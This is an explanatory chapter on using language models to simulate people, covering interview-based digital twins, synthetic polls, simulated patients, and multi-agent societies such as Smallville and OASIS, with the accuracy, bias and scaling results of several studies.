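A person's record in one kind of task barely helped Cross-Centaur predict their choices in another. Most digital twins are given much more information about the person, such as a two-hour interview or the answers to hundreds of questions. This information goes into the prompt, so the twins need no special training. Two large studies tested whether an LLM can use it to answer as that person would. In one, the twins came fairly close on a national survey. In the other, they were hardly more accurate than simulations given only the person's age, income, politics and other demographic facts.

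### A thousand interviews

In the summer of 2024, Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours. It followed the script of the American Voices Project, which asks people for their life story and their views on society, and chose its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

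An earlier analysis used GPT-4o, and the revision of November 2026 uses Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers simulated each person five times, changing only what the prompt said about that person. When a prompt included survey answers, they removed the answer to the question being asked. The table shows how often each simulation's answer exactly matched the person's own on the General Social Survey. The last two columns, calculated from these results, show the usual adjustment for test-retest agreement and the fairer one that first subtracts the baseline.

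| Basis of the prediction | Exact matches | Divided by the test-retest figure | Share of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
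| Person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer scores 75% on the scale that produces the 92%, the figure a company selling digital twins would naturally quote. The last column gives a fairer measure, which is how much of the gap between such guessing and people's consistency in repeating their own answers a simulation closes. The best simulation closed about two thirds of that gap, which is still a good result.

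In the same column, the usual persona prompt, which gives the LLM a person's age, gender, race and politics, did only about one percentage point better than always choosing the most common answer. The comparison slightly favours this baseline, which used the participants' actual answers, whereas the LLM had to infer the common ones. When Park and colleagues took the most common answers from the public 2022 survey instead, the baseline was 56.3% on the questions that the surveys shared.

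The interviews sometimes helped by containing the answer to a question, but more often they helped the model infer it. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for instance, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. The interviews gave some basis for this kind of inference on about four in ten of the scored questions.

Much of each two-hour interview was unnecessary. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so the model was relying mostly on the content of people's answers rather than their wording.

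### Where more information stopped helping

The correlations for personality make the simulations look more accurate than they are. Simulations based on demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on five traits, and adding interviews and survey answers raised it to 0.86. Yet the average error of the demographic simulations, 0.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, was the same as the error from giving everyone the average score. Their correlation may be high mostly because nearly everyone scores higher on certain traits than on others. Adding interviews and survey answers also reduced the error to 0.47, which is clearer evidence that they revealed something about individuals.

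In the economic games, the extra information didn't improve the predictions. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between the simulated choice and the real one. The distance was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with two-hour interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The same people's choices two weeks apart differed by only 0.21 on average, so individuals were consistent in ways the model failed to predict, even with the interviews.

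One possible reason is that people describe their values in an interview without revealing how they act on them when money is at stake. Park and colleagues suggest also asking people to make hypothetical choices about dividing money. This could plausibly help, because the ultimatum-game agents described earlier became more human-like when their prompts included measured traits such as dislike of inequality.

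The other reason is hyper-rationality, a lean towards the choice that earns the most. Simulations given interviews and survey answers leaned this way as much as those given only demographic facts. The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers and choices. Its error in the games was lower, at 0.24, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. It also erred in the opposite direction, contributing more to others than people do.

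Fine-tuning worked much better on the survey, where the same model reached 75.2% with interviews and survey answers. It reached 62.2% with only demographic facts, so training on other people's answers did not make up for having less information about the person.

Across the whole sample, the additional information roughly halved most of the distortions that Park and colleagues measured but removed none.

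| | Demographic facts | Interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average error in the mean answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

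The first row shows variance compression. The third and fourth rows show a related problem: simulated people are too consistent. Real conservatives often hold a few liberal views, and real liberals a few conservative ones, but a model given someone's politics tends to make all their other views match. Even with the best of these simulations, a political scientist studying polarisation would find the link between attitudes and ideology to be about one and a half times as strong as it really is.

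### Five hundred answers and nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues built their twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who had each answered over 500 questions. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and several classic experiments, and took nearly two and a half hours on average to answer. Between April and June 2025, the researchers invited the same people to join 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions from the new studies as each participant, with that person's earlier answers in the prompt.

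The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, including whether someone would share a particular article, apply for a particular job or accept an algorithm's role in hiring. Accuracy here is the distance-based measure, so it can't be compared directly with the exact matches above.

| | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| LLM with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
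| LLM with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The full twins and the demographic simulations did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, in accuracy. The correlation improved, but only to 0.20, which is weak. If answers followed a normal distribution, the answers of twins with this correlation would rank two random people correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

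An earlier paper on Twin-2K-500 gave a more favorable impression. According to Peng and colleagues, it reported an accuracy of 72%, or 88% after dividing by test-retest agreement. The new studies found about the same accuracy but also compared it with simpler methods, which the earlier paper had not done.

Peng and colleagues argue that the twins relied on demographic stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed by an average of 0.132 from those of the demographic simulations and 0.252 from those of the real people. The comparison probably overstates the problem, because people's answers include random variation that no simulation could match, while two simulations run on the same model tend to resemble each other. Still, random variation doesn't explain why hundreds of extra answers did not make the twins more accurate.

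The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and some of their errors consistently leaned in one direction. The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms, less bothered by targeted advertising and less likely to say they used Netflix and TikTok. A technology company that tested a new product on these twins could therefore overestimate how well people would receive it.

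The twins were also hyper-rational. In two studies with factual questions, they tended to display perfect knowledge. They did not show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior version of a product makes people more likely to choose the better version. They also did not show the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when it lies between two extremes. These failures matter in market research because companies use such tests to decide which products to put next to each other.

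### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies calculate correlations. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier version of the interview study calculated its much higher correlations across questions, not across people. The revision reports a correlation of 0.64 for survey questions with ordered answers. This is a latent correlation, meaning it estimates the correlation between the attitudes behind the recorded answers. Latent correlations are usually higher than ordinary ones, so 0.64 can't be compared directly with 0.20.

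The measures don't fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, because each study also compared its twins with demographic simulations on the same scale. Richer information added 12 percentage points of accuracy in one study and almost nothing in the other.

A better model is another possible explanation. With GPT-4o, the interviews and survey answers corrected less of the error in average answers than with Claude Opus 5.5. But when Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, none did better than GPT-4.1, whose correlation rose to only 0.23 at its best setting. Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1. A model from late 2026 might do better on these questions, and the data are public, so anyone can test this.

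In the study by Park and colleagues, survey answers alone worked as well as interviews alone, so the interviews are not the reason either. However, those survey answers came from the same survey as the question being predicted. Someone's confidence in Congress is a good guide to their confidence in the Supreme Court, but personality scores and arithmetic puzzles are a much poorer guide to whether they would accept a hiring algorithm.

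Both teams ran a test that supports this explanation. They trained decision trees, a conventional statistical method without an LLM, to predict people's answers from the same kind of background information. Unlike the twins, the trees could learn from other participants' answers to the question being predicted. On the General Social Survey, the trees reached 72.6%, almost the same as the best twins. On the new questions in the other study, even trees trained on 650 people had a correlation below 0.29. The twins did as well on this measure as trees trained on about 180 people.

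So the information the researchers had collected could predict the survey answers, but mostly not the new outcomes. A better method might still find more in the Twin-2K-500 answers, since 650 people is a small sample for learning from over 500 questions. But the trees' results suggest that the twins' success depends heavily on whether the background information is relevant. The LLM has an advantage over the trees because it can use relevant information well without any training data on the question, but it can't make up for missing information.

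The tests of stereotyping fit this account. Park and colleagues found that simulations based on demographics agreed with a simulated generic respondent 75% of the time, but with the actual person only 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic respondent 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Relevant information made the simulations more like the person than like a generic respondent, the reverse of what happened in the Twin-2K-500 studies.

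The disagreement also matters commercially, because the interview study led to a start-up, Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour and, as Peng and colleagues note, has raised $100 million. Three of the study's researchers, including Joon Sung Park, co-founded the company, and a fourth owns shares in it. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. They did not register the combined interview-and-survey simulation or the distortion measures in advance, though they plainly report the failure in the economic games. Outside researchers can apply for the survey responses but not the interview transcripts, so they can't fully repeat the part that used interviews.

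### From individuals to polls

Many synthetic polls give an LLM a list of personas that matches the population and report the average of its answers. A pollster doesn't need to know how any particular person will answer, so these polls can rely on individual errors cancelling out. If the LLM overstates some people's support for a policy and understates other people's, the average may still be accurate.

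The best method for predicting individuals can be a bad one for polling. Suppose that 70% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats support a policy, and that the model knows only each person's party. Its most accurate method is to predict support for every Republican and opposition for every Democrat, which is right 70% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the simulated poll correctly shows 50% support overall, but wrongly shows 100% support among Republicans and none among Democrats. If the model instead drew each answer at random with those probabilities, the party figures would be correct, but it would match individuals only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

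Tests of synthetic polls show a similar pattern. In a series of reports, the polling company Verasight compared LLM answers with those of its own survey respondents. According to Morris and Leff (2026) in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the first report found errors of less than four percentage points in the overall results for frequently asked political questions. For subgroups, the error averaged about 10 points, and for the smallest groups it reached 30. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if synthetic polls fail, but independent tests have found broadly similar results.

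The largest of these comes from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation that polls real people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic surveys using digital twins gave poor estimates of public opinion, especially for Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal (Smith, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, 2026). The twins would produce both errors if they too often gave the typical answer for their group, as in the example of the two parties.

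The interview study found much less political bias. On questions related to ideology, its demographic simulations leaned liberal by only 0.03 standard deviations, and its best twins had almost no lean. This is consistent with Pew's result, because a simulation can make conservatives too conservative and liberals too liberal without leaning either way overall. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst predicted ideological groups was 7.9 percentage points with demographic facts and 5.2 with interviews and survey answers. The second gap is about as large as the difference in how consistently those groups answered when asked twice, so better information may have removed most of the avoidable gap.

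Models are less accurate on new poll questions than on familiar ones. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, twins came within about two points of the human result on approval of Donald Trump and on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer questions, the errors were as large as 12.8 points. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, so a model can learn the usual figures from its training text. But people commission polls mostly to find out something they don't already know, and on those questions the model has less relevant text to learn from.

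Adding more simulated people doesn't solve the problem. For a poll of n people, the expected squared error is

squared error = bias² + σ²/n

where the bias is the part of the error that would remain with an unlimited number of respondents, and σ is the standard deviation of their answers. When opinion is evenly split, going from 500 real people to 5,000 cuts the random part of the error from about 2.2 percentage points to 0.7. When Verasight went from 500 simulated people to 5,000, the total error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Nearly all of it was bias, which more copies of the same model can't reduce. A margin of error calculated from 5,000 simulated respondents would look reassuringly small and be almost meaningless.

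Repeating a synthetic poll is also a poor check on its accuracy. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research centre's blog, describes a study by Steffen Jahn and colleagues that ran a survey about plant-based meat in three successive weeks. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and surveyed three samples of real people for comparison. The synthetic results could be consistent from week to week without matching people's answers equally well. Even that consistency depends on keeping the prompt the same. In some tests, changing the order of the facts about each respondent has shifted the overall result by more than ten percentage points.

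Data leakage can't easily spoil a test on an upcoming election, because nobody knows the result in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts of the margin between the two parties in 14 races. The root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily, was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 for averages of real polls taken on the same day. With only 14 races, the difference could be partly luck. But where good polls already exist, the synthetic data would have to be clearly better, or similarly accurate and much cheaper, to be worth using.

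Researchers often want to know why people hold an opinion as well as how many do, so they use regressions to estimate how answers vary with characteristics such as age or party. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the characteristics of real respondents to the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, and asked for their feelings about various social and political groups. In regressions on the synthetic answers, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data. That model is long out of date, but the exaggerated links between attitudes and ideology in Claude Opus 5.5's answers suggest that newer models have reduced this problem but not removed it.

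### Simulated patients

Developers also use simulated people to test products before release. A medical chatbot, for example, can talk to thousands of LLM "patients" overnight. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) checked how well such tests predict what happens with real users. In the randomised study, 1,298 people in Britain read a description of a medical problem and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used a chatbot based on one of three LLMs, and a control group used whatever sources they normally would.

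When given the descriptions directly, the LLMs named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same LLMs did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. This was partly because users often left out important details. When the researchers had LLMs play the users, the simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted how real users fared.

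This failure differs from a wrong answer on a survey. To predict how a chatbot will perform, a simulated patient has to be confused or forgetful in the ways real patients are, and to misunderstand some of the advice. Models trained to be clear and well informed are poorly suited to this, and the digital twins' hyper-rationality suggests that more background information wouldn't be enough to fix it. Developers can use simulated patients to find faults that appear even with an ideal user, but they need to test the product with members of the public to find out whether it is safe for them.

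### Pilots, averages and predictions about one person

Piloting is the most promising use, because the researcher will collect human data anyway and a mistake does little harm. A researcher with several ideas could use a simulation to decide which to try first. In the five experiments run by Park and colleagues, the simulated effect sizes had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones when the twins had interviews and survey answers. But five experiments are few, and the researchers chose them partly because 1,000 participants would be enough to detect their effects. In the one experiment where people showed no significant effect, the demographic simulations produced a significant effect, while the best twins did not.

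A simulated pilot is a bad way to decide how many participants to recruit. Suppose a treatment changes people's answers by 0.2 standard deviations. A study needs about 390 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting this. If a simulation exaggerates the effect 4.9 times, as the best twins typically did, the calculation gives about 17 people per group. A study that small would have less than a 10% chance of detecting the real effect.

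Asking colleagues to forecast an experiment's results may work as well as simulating its participants. Peng et al. had 68 people, mostly academics and managers, forecast the results of five of their experiments. In all five, the average effect among real participants fell within the 95% confidence interval of the forecasts. The forecasters were much worse at predicting what the digital twins would do, which suggests that experience with human subjects does not reliably help people predict when a simulation will go wrong.

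The accuracy of the twins' averages can be expressed as the number of real people whose average answer would be equally accurate. The average answer of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of 1/n, in squared standard deviations. The twins' averages in the 19 studies were off by 0.352 standard deviations on average, and 0.352² is about 0.12, so Peng and colleagues estimate that they are about as accurate as the average of ten people. The same calculation gives about 40 people for the best twins in the interview study, whose averages were off by 0.16. Both numbers are slightly too high, because squaring an average error understates the average squared error.

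Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in all. They suggest that interview-based twins are worth building only if researchers will use them many times, on questions related to what the interviews covered. For a single new question, asking a few hundred real people would be cheaper and more accurate. Synthetic averages are easier to justify for rough estimates on familiar topics, as long as nobody relies much on the results for subgroups.

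The case for individual forecasts is weakest. Even on the General Social Survey, where the twins did well, the best ones were wrong about more than a quarter of a person's answers. They did no better than the group average at predicting what the person would do with real money. A charity could perhaps use twins to decide which people on a long mailing list to write to first, since a weak correlation is better than a random order and a wasted letter costs little. A bank using a customer's twin to decide how much risk that customer would accept could not tolerate as many errors, and it could simply ask the customer.

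## Simulated societies and the effect of scale

Each digital twin answered alone, so a mistake about one person did not affect the others. In a simulated society, agents also talk, trade or post messages, and they read what other agents write. Researchers build these societies to study group behaviour, such as how a rumour spreads or a custom develops.

### Smallville

The best-known example is Smallville, a cartoon town that Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) presented in *Generative Agents*. It had 25 agents, all running on GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI has since replaced. Each agent started with a one-paragraph description of its character, job and relationships, and the simulation ran for two days of game time.

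Two days of events would not fit into GPT-3.5's prompt. The program therefore stored everything an agent did or saw as a dated sentence, and chose which sentences to show the LLM by scoring them on three things:

- Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the LLM gives when the memory is stored. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush out got 8.
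- Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program turns both into lists of numbers and calculates their cosine similarity, which is higher for closer meanings.

The program rescaled each measure so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest 1, then added the three. The memories with the highest totals went into the prompt.

In an invented example, someone asks Tom, one of the agents, whether there is a Valentine's Day party. He has four memories, and the prompt has room for two of them.

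| Tom's memory | Hours since last retrieved | Importance | Relevance | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella said she is giving a party | 30 | 5 | 0.85 | 0 + 0.67 + 1 = 1.67 |
| He and Isabella will discuss the election at the party | 6 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.82 + 0.83 + 0.86 = 2.51 |
| Sam is running for mayor | 3 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.93 + 1 + 0.29 = 2.21 |
| He restocked a shelf | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.00 |

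The invitation is the most relevant memory, but it ranks third and is left out. Its recency score is 0.86 (0.995^30) before rescaling and becomes 0 only because the other memories are newer. Tom would know what he meant to discuss at the party but not that there was a party. Tom gave this sort of answer in the actual simulation, and Park and colleagues traced it to his retrieving one memory but not the other.

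With retrieval alone, the agents also drew no general conclusions from their memories. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, a student called Klaus named a neighbour he only ever passed in the dormitory. Park and colleagues therefore added a step called reflection. Whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the LLM generated three questions about the latest 100 memories and then some conclusions, for example that Klaus was dedicated to his research. The program stored these conclusions as new memories. When Klaus had access to them, he chose Maria, who also did research.

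The third component was planning. Without it, the LLM had Klaus eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1, since lunch is a sensible answer at each of those times. So the program had the LLM plan each day in advance, first in five to eight blocks and then in steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and revise the plan when something happened.

At the start, only Isabella knew about her party and only Sam knew that he was running for mayor. Two days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. Five of the 12 agents Isabella invited came. Nobody knows whether that turnout is realistic, because there was no real town to compare it with.

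### What the judges were judging

Park and colleagues tested believability instead. They had 100 people watch a replay of an agent's life and then rank five sets of answers to interview questions. Four sets came from versions of the program, and the fifth from crowdworkers who had watched the same replay and answered in character. The ratings below work much like chess ratings.

| Source of the answers | Rating |
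|---|---|
| Full program | 29.9 |
| Without reflection | 26.9 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.6 |
| Crowdworkers | 23.0 |
| Without any of the stored memories | 21.2 |

The full program was rated above the human crowdworkers, so the rating can't measure closeness to human behaviour. The crowdworkers were describing a life they had only watched on a screen, and many of the questions depended on remembering it well. The result supports the narrower conclusion that memory, reflection and planning each made an agent's answers more convincing.

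Evaluators fail to tell sound decisions from unsound ones when both come with a fluent justification, a wider problem that Taillandier and colleagues call the Fluency Fallacy. The researchers found some of Smallville's faults only by looking at what the agents did over the two days. Agents walked into shops after closing time and into an occupied bathroom. Isabella rarely rejected suggestions for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a networking event, and she eventually reported an interest in literature that she had picked up from the others. Park and colleagues suspect that post-training had made the agents too cooperative. In an interview this would look like politeness, but it could badly distort a study of how opinions spread.

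### From 25 agents to a million

Later projects are far larger. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, simulate the social networks X and Reddit with up to a million agents. The program recommends posts to each agent and keeps track of time. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists the group effects that appeared at this scale, including the spread of misinformation, polarisation and herd behaviour. AgentSociety, which Jinghua Piao and colleagues presented in 2025, has more than 10,000 agents that travel, socialise and take part in an economy. According to Taillandier and colleagues, its makers compared the results with social indicators and with surveys such as the General Social Survey. Comparison with real data is a better test than believability, though a match in the totals doesn't show that the agents reached them as people would.

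The number of agents in such a simulation can overstate how many separate decisions the LLM makes. In OASIS, many agents are inactive at any given time, and some actions don't involve the LLM. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) describes another project that reached 8.4 million agents by sorting them into types and applying one LLM answer to a whole group, so it made far fewer than 8.4 million separate decisions. These shortcuts are reasonable, since the textbook describes every large simulation as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each one.

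### Do agents form conventions?

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports a smaller, more controlled experiment that is easier to interpret. It uses the naming game, which researchers had already run with people. In each round, the program picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent sees its own last five rounds. The prompt describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a group, so no agent has a reason to seek agreement across the group.

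All the agents in a group still came to use the same letter. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models and longer with Llama 2. Groups of 200 also converged.

Some letters won more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference in the first round. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters. After one pair of failed rounds, agents chose M next 85% of the time. After the same two rounds with the letters swapped, they chose Q 45% of the time. If the agents had treated the letters alike, the two figures would have been equal. The bias therefore appeared only after agents had played some rounds, and testing each agent on its first move would have missed it.

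The researchers also added agents that always used the losing letter. Once there were enough of these, the whole group switched. The number needed depended on which letter the group had been using, whereas experiments with people point to a threshold of about 25%.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections. The first is that the program narrows an agent's options to the last letter that matched, which makes later matches more likely. The second is that the models may have learned the game from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy, and many predicted that the players would converge. The agents' behaviour alone would not show whether they act as people do or reproduce what the literature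 reports.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the narrowing of options as a standard part of the game, and point out that it doesn't explain how pairs that have settled on different letters come to agree. On the second objection, they asked the models whether they were facing one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. Sticking to the first successful letter works against one opponent, but in a group it would keep different pairs on different letters. They add that an agent following a memorised script should not give way to a determined minority. Some Llama 3.1 groups even abandoned an established letter without any such minority.

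A simple calculation supports the reply. In their second round, agents almost always kept a letter that had succeeded and changed one that had failed. Suppose there are only two letters and every agent always follows this rule. When an agent choosing A meets one choosing B, both switch, so the number of agents choosing each letter stays the same. Matching pairs don't switch, so a mixed group would never agree. Agreement must therefore come from something else, probably how the agents use longer histories.

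So leakage probably doesn't account for the whole result. But the agreement is still weak evidence that LLMs behave like people, because a simple mathematical model with no LLM produces much the same curve. Flint Ashery and colleagues say explicitly that they are not treating LLMs as proxies for human participants. Leakage may be a bigger problem in games with a famous human result. When the researchers informally asked models about the ultimatum game in early 2024, most said they had based their choices on the existing literature.

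### How plausible agents make a wrong society

Small faults in each agent can spread through the agents' interactions and produce a group result that looks realistic but isn't. Taillandier and colleagues call this general problem the micro-to-macro validity gap. It can happen in at least three ways.

Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more agents doesn't cancel those mistakes out, as the synthetic polls showed. In a simulated society, a shared mistake can also change the situation for every agent. For example, most of the GPT-3.5 commuters chose the expressway and jammed it.

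Too little variety among agents can reverse a simulation's result even when their average is accurate. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how in 1978 with a model of thresholds. Suppose 100 people will each pass on a rumour once enough others have done so. One person needs nobody else to start, the next needs one other person, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person passes it on, which is enough for the second, and so on until the rumour reaches everybody. If a simulation instead gives all 100 agents thresholds between 40 and 59, with the same average of 49.5, nobody starts and the rumour does not spread. An interviewer would find nothing odd about any of these agents, since many people do wait until about half of their acquaintances have spoken.

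Giving the agents different personas at the start helps only partly. Taillandier and colleagues cite evidence that models drift back towards generic, socially acceptable answers, and that forcing them to stay distinctive can produce caricatures.

Errors can also build up over time. When someone asked the agent Isabella about the election, she correctly named Sam as a candidate but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. If she had repeated this to another agent, the program would have stored it in the same way as a true report. If each retelling has a 5% chance of adding a false detail, about 40% of stories will contain at least one after ten retellings (1 − 0.95^10).

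The agents' opinions can also move too close together. Taillandier and colleagues propose measuring this with

homogenisation at step t = 1 − (variance of opinions at step t ÷ variance at the start)

If each round of conversation reduces the spread of opinions (their standard deviation) by 5%, then 36% of the spread is left after 20 rounds, and the index is 0.87. People influence each other too, so a rise in the index is a fault only if the agents converge faster than people would, or on the model's default opinion. Running the simulation again won't reveal this, because every run reaches the same result.

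They also propose a check on whether the interaction between agents matters. The researcher replaces the LLM agents with simple ones that don't interact and that choose at random, making each choice as often as the LLM agents did. If the simulated network polarises just as much, the conversations between agents don't explain the polarisation. This would be a good test for claims about herd behaviour in a million-agent network, and it would be inexpensive because the replacement agents need no LLM.

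### Do larger models help?

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, studied whether models simulate people better when trained with more computing power. They used 85 small models that shared a design and a source of training text, each trained with between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations, and 35 open models with up to 70 billion weights. All were base models, which avoids the loss of variety that post-training causes.

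The models predicted how groups in 17 countries and territories answered the World Values Survey, what participants chose in the Psych-101 experiments, and how Americans in a long-running study answered in 2019, given their earlier answers. Among the 85 controlled models, error fell steadily on all three tasks as computing power rose. Computing power accounted for 97% of the variation in error on Psych-101, 88% on the long-running study and 85% on the values survey.

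Accuracy improved with scale much faster in some studies than in others. In one experiment on learning from rewards, the best open model predicted 72% of choices, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that about 40 times more computing power would raise this to 90%. In the long-running study, the best model reached 65%. They estimate that gaining another five percentage points there would take over 1,000 times more computing power, and they expect accuracy to level off at 77% at best.

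Greater scale showed little prospect of improving predictions for about a third of the experiments in Psych-101. Some of these measured risk aversion, which varies from one session to the next even in the same person. In another, the rewards of different options were correlated, so a participant who had tried one option could guess the rewards of others. People have their own rules of thumb for such guesses, and the controlled models became no better at predicting them as computing power grew. Even after the researchers fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights on Psych-101, the largest were not significantly better than the smallest on four of the five experiments where scale had helped least.

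However, the conclusion that scale fails on these tasks is a little too strong. Among the open models, which are larger, general ability accounted for 36% of the variation in error on the task with correlated rewards and 46% in one of the studies of risky choice. More capable models did better in both cases, though the gains were small.

How closely general ability tracked a model's success in simulating opinions depended on the country. It accounted for 60% of the variation between open models in simulating Canadians, but only 8% for people in Myanmar and 6% for Pakistanis. The relationship tended to be stronger for countries whose cities appeared more often in a sample of training text. Among the controlled models, which all learned from the same body of text, computing power accounted for 90% of the variation for Myanmar. The open models did not share the same training text, so its content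 may matter more for Myanmar than how capable the model is.

### The Myanmar forecast

Ziems and colleagues make one very hopeful forecast about Myanmar. They measured error on the values survey with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

sum over all answers of p × log(p/q)

where p is the share of people who gave an answer and q is the share the model predicted. It is 0 for a perfect match. The best open model had an error of 0.48 for Myanmar. With natural logarithms, a model would get that score if people were evenly split on a question and it predicted a split of 89 to 11. Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times more computing power would bring this error close to zero.

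They get 83 from 10^(0.48/0.25), where 0.25 is the slope of the trend for Myanmar. This assumes that every tenfold increase in computing power subtracts 0.25 from the error. But the scaling law they state earlier in the paper relates the logarithm of the error to the logarithm of computing power. Under that law, a tenfold increase multiplies the error by 10^−0.25, or 0.56, and 83 times more computing power gives

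0.48 × 83^−0.25 = 0.16

An error of that size is equivalent to predicting a 76 to 24 split when people are evenly divided. It would be a big improvement, but the simulation would still be too inaccurate to rely on for a close vote.

The caption to Ziems and colleagues' charts of individual countries describes the improvement as "log-linear", which usually means that the error itself falls in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. If so, the 83 follows from the charts, and the equation earlier in the paper doesn't fit. Even then, the line would give an error of −0.02 at 100 times more computing power. This measure can't be negative, so the curve has to flatten before that. The calculation also combines a starting point from the large open models with a slope from the small controlled ones. Ziems and colleagues ask readers to treat such extrapolations as rough magnitudes.

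These results do not show whether a larger model makes a better simulated society, because every model in the study answered alone. They also do not cover the post-trained models that most simulations use. Saxena and colleagues note that the most advanced of these often become hyper-rational in economic tests.

### What a simulated decision costs

Running Smallville's 25 agents for two days cost thousands of dollars. Even a total of $2,000 would be $40 per agent per day, and at that rate a town of 10,000 agents would cost $20 million for 50 days. Prices have fallen a great deal since then. Saxena and colleagues measured the time and cost of a single decision with current LLMs and with decision models. Decision models are a new kind of model that takes a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. The researchers then estimated the time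 and cost for 10,000 agents to make one decision in each of 50 periods, with ten requests running at a time.

| | Type | Seconds per decision | Dollars per 1,000 decisions | Whole simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | LLM | 6.10 | 1.17 | $585, 85 hours |
| GPT-6 Sol | LLM | 1.71 | 0.87 | $436, 24 hours |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LLM | 2.04 | 0.14 | $69, 28 hours |
| GPT-6 Luna | LLM | 2.12 | 0.05 | $25, 29 hours |
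| Jev | Decision model | 0.24 | 0.022 | $11, 3.3 hours |
| Perplexity | Decision model | 0.32 | 0.006 | $3, 4.5 hours |

These figures assume one short question per decision. An agent with Smallville's memory, reflection and planning needs many calls to the model and much longer prompts. The advantage of decision models also shrinks when there are many options. To choose among 464 occupations, a simulated worker would need three calls to a decision model, each narrowing the options. Jev would then cost $33, more than GPT-6 Luna.

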